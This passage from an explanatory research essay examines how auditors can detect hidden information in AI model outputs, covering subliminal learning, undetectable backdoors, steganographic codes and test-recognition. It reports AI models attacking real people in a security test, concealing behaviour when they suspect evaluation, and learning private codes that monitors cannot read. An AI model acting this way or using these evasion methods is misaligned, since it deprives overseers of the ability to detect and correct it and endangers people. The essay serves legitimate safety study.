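Later work found that the effect is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) told a teacher model to love a particular animal and had it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything else, then trained students on 10,000 of the remaining examples. The effect appeared with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. It was strongest with an addition of intermediate size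 and disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights.

Despite that result, the numbers could still have contained information about the animal. They were of the same kind whichever way the student trained on them, so the results differed because of what each student could extract. It is also unclear how far the finding extends to the OpenAI models in the original study, because OpenAI doesn't disclose its fine-tuning method.

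The trait also depended on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues trained one student with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT. When tested with the same prompt, it mentioned wolves in 97.9% of replies to questions such as what its favourite animal was. The student was actually a Qwen model, and with Qwen's default prompt it mentioned wolves in 0.9% of replies. An auditor who used only the default prompt would probably have found nothing unusual.

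An auditor who has the original model can gain the same advantage as the student by training a fresh student on the suspect outputs. But this requires access to more than the outputs, and a failure would be hard to interpret because the effect depends heavily on the method and prompt.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The coin protects the secret even from an observer with unlimited computing power, but each hidden bit needs a new toss. A short cryptographic key can replace the tosses, but it protects the secret only from observers who can't perform an enormous calculation.

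Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to planted behaviour in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They consider a company that pays an outsider to train a classifier, such as one that approves loans. The outsider builds in a backdoor that lets anyone with the secret key get whichever decision they want by slightly altering an application.

They prove that an efficient tester who can send inputs to both the honest classifier and the backdoored one has only a negligible probability of finding an input on which the two disagree. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, meaning codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a key can produce. Most cryptographers accept this assumption, though nobody has proved it. Even after seeing some altered applications, the tester can't create a new one.

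A rare activation condition was easier to find if the auditor could guess its subject, but finding an input that activates this backdoor is as hard as forging a digital signature. If a random input activates it with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, a billion billion random tests would have about a 3 in 10²¹ chance of activating it at least once. An observer with unlimited time could still detect the backdoor by trying every input, so the full set of replies does leak its existence.

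The theorem assumes a tester who only sends inputs. In this construction, someone who read the classifier's code could find the part that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues give another construction that withstands inspection of the weights, but only for certain simple kinds of model and under stronger assumptions. The results also concern backdoors that a trainer builds deliberately, and don't imply that ordinary training produces them. A backdoor that needs a key does nothing until someone uses the key.

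### Tests that a model recognises

An audit measures only how much the model leaks during the audit. Suppose the model answers by coin toss whenever it detects a test, and otherwise always states the one-bit secret. Its replies leak 0 bits in every test it detects and 1 bit in ordinary use. More tests of the same kind would make the auditor more confident in the incorrect estimate of 0 bits.

Current models often suspect they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

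If a model hid an objective whenever it suspected a test, only 4% of tests would show its normal behaviour, and an auditor would need 25 times as many tests. But a model can suspect a test and still behave normally. It may also suspect tests just as often in real use, in which case the two channels could be the same.

A model's stated suspicion that it is being tested is a poor guide to what it would do elsewhere. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) examines a security test in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. When the researchers recreated the situation in simulation, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore recommend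 treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model believed nothing was real. Good behaviour by a model that suspects a test is much weaker evidence.

### Training against the measure

Developers may want to train a model until a leakage measure falls to zero. Suppose a model starts out always stating its yes/no secret, and training penalises it whenever a decoder reads the secret correctly. The penalty is lowest when the decoder is right only half the time. The model could reach that point by making its replies independent of the secret, or by using a hidden coin flip, known to another reader, to choose between stating the secret and stating its opposite. The decoder's score is the same in both cases.

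Which of these the training produces probably depends on whether the information helps with something else the training rewards. If it doesn't, no reward favors keeping it in the replies. If it does, a model scores better by passing the information on in a form the decoder can't read than by removing it.

Anwar and colleagues showed how penalising mentions of nationality can remove them from a model's text while its decisions still depend on nationality. They trained a model to summarise loan applications and then decide on each loan from its own summary. In the training data, English applicants were always rejected and Welsh applicants always accepted. The training rewarded a negative tone for English applicants and a positive one for Welsh applicants, and penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model's decisions matched the data about 90% of the time, while the legitimate rule,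 that income should exceed expenses, would have matched it 70% of the time.

Anwar and colleagues asked the trained model and the original one to infer nationality from the summaries, which didn't help either model. Yet both could predict the loan decision with 88% accuracy. The decisions in the data depended only on nationality, so anyone who knew that rule could have inferred nationality from a predicted decision. An auditor who had tested only for nationality would have reported no leak.

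The researchers trained the tone deliberately, so this experiment doesn't show that a penalty alone would produce it. Anwar and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Farquhar and colleagues in which the model first conveyed the information through tone. After much more training, it switched to a private code that the original model was worse at decoding.

The AuditBench models trained more strongly against confessing were harder to audit, even though they still had their planted behaviours. A model may not need extra training to conceal something. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's tests, describes recent models as better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, although this was still difficult for them to sustain over tens of thousands of words.

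### Comparing two readers

Anwar and colleagues propose measuring the difference between readers directly. They compare a receiver, which may know how to read a hidden message, with a sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't. Each does a task with and without the message. If U is the best average score a reader can achieve, the message's value to that reader is

I = U(with the message) − U(without it),

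and the steganographic gap is

Δ = I_receiver − I_sentinel.

Dividing the gap by I_receiver normalises it to 1 − I_sentinel / I_receiver. The result is 1 if only the receiver benefits and 0 if the receiver and sentinel benefit equally. This extends usable information to any way of scoring a task.

In the coin example, the task is to guess the secret. A receiver who knows the toss improves from 50% to 100% accuracy, while a sentinel who doesn't know it stays at 50%. The gap is 50 percentage points, or 1 when normalised. The comparison therefore detects a message that is perfectly secure by Cachin's definition, because it measures what readers can do with the text rather than how the text looks.

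Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on a puzzle in which a model tracks whether a coin shows heads or tails after a series of flips. They trained one model to reason plainly, one to reason with two codewords, and one to reason with four. The same model wrote the reasoning and acted as the receiver.

| Receiver | Sentinel | Receiver's gain in accuracy | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four codewords | Plain reasoning | 52 points | 0.92 |
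| Four codewords | Two codewords | 52 points | 0.29 |
| Two codewords | Plain reasoning | 50 points | 0.70 |
| Plain reasoning | Plain reasoning | 35 points | 0.01 |

A normalised gap of 0.92 means the sentinel gained only about 4 points from reasoning that gave the receiver 52. In both middle rows the sentinel lacked two of the codewords, yet the gaps are 0.29 and 0.70. Counting the missing codewords would therefore not have predicted how much of the reasoning the sentinel could use.

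The choice of sentinel matters in other ways too. A sentinel with more time to think decoded more, which reduced the gap. A weaker sentinel sometimes produced a negative gap, because it had more to gain from plain reasoning than the receiver did. In another test, a version of GPT-4.1 learned to write its reasoning in cipher, and sentinels based on GPT-4.1 understood more of it than those based on GPT-5. As with subliminal learning, a shared origin may have helped, although Anwar and colleagues suggest that the newer models' stricter safeguards could also explain the difference. A positive gap can also mean that the receiver is more capable, so they suggest comparing several sentinels to check for this.

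The gap also depends on the task. In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues disguised the words in pieces of reasoning but left the numbers readable. They had also inserted remarks about being in an evaluation into some of the texts. The gap was close to zero when the task was to solve the problem, but it rose sharply as they disguised more words when the task was to detect the remarks. An auditor who used only the problem-solving task would have missed the hidden remarks.

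An auditor can run the comparison without access to weights if they can give the same text to both models. But a receiver that knows about the test can pretend not to understand. In the coin example, a receiver that answers at random gains nothing, so the measured gap is zero. Anwar and colleagues argue that pretending convincingly isn't easy, because a model that ignored its own reasoning altogether would look suspicious. They also acknowledge that the measure misses a message that the receiver acts on only after the test.

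The measure can also miss hidden objectives. An objective in a model's weights is available to the model in every conversation, so the model doesn't need to send itself a message about it, and the objective can change the model's behaviour without creating a gap. The loan model also had no positive gap, because its tone was as readable to the original model as to the trained one.

### Limits that hold against any concealer

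Some upper bounds hold even for a reader with the key. Let K be the key, such as the coin toss, and suppose that it is independent of the secret and that only M different replies are possible. Then

I(S;O,K) = I(S;K) + I(S;O|K) ≤ 0 + log₂ M.

A yes/no reply can therefore still leak at most 1 bit, and with the hidden coin it leaks the full bit to a reader who knows the toss. The drawback is still that the provider must restrict the replies severely.

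Differential privacy has to hold separately for every value of the key, which here is the coin toss. If the coin is fair and the reader can't see the toss, "yes" is equally likely under both secrets, so the replies appear to satisfy the condition with ε = 0. But they don't satisfy it for any finite ε if the reader knows the toss. The provider must therefore add the noise itself and keep its random numbers secret from the model, the trainer and every reader. As before, stronger protection makes the replies less useful.

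Remaining undetectable also limits how much a concealer can hide. *Capacity of Steganographic Channels* (2008) shows that under Cachin's perfect security, each message can hide at most as much information as the entropy of ordinary messages. If ordinary replies are "yes" 90% of the time and "no" otherwise, the limit is 0.47 bits per reply. If a trusted model would always give the same reply, a concealer can't hide anything without changing that reply. To use this limit, a provider needs a trusted model for comparison and a task where the right reply doesn't depend on the secret.

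For test recognition, the bound depends on how closely tests resemble real use. Suppose that, for any method of detecting tests, the share of tests it flags exceeds the share of real conversations it flags by at most v. Any rule a model uses to decide when to hide is such a method, so the rate of any behaviour can differ between tests and real use by at most v. This holds for every model that conceals, but it gives little protection against rare harm. With v = 1%, a model that never misbehaves in tests could still misbehave in 10 million of a billion real conversations.

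The hidden coin leaks exactly nothing to anyone without the key, so no positive lower bound on what an auditor learns from the text can hold for every concealer. An auditor can still get a guarantee about harm by checking a random sample of real replies, chosen after the model has written them. The model can't behave differently in the replies that will be checked, because nobody has chosen them when it writes them. As with rare activation conditions, a 95% chance of catching harm that occurs in one reply in a million requires about 3 million checks. Some of the harm may already have happened by then, unless the provider holds back every reply until the auditor has had the chance to check it. The auditor must also be able to recognise the harm on sight, and can't do so if a harmful reply looks ordinary to everyone except its intended reader.
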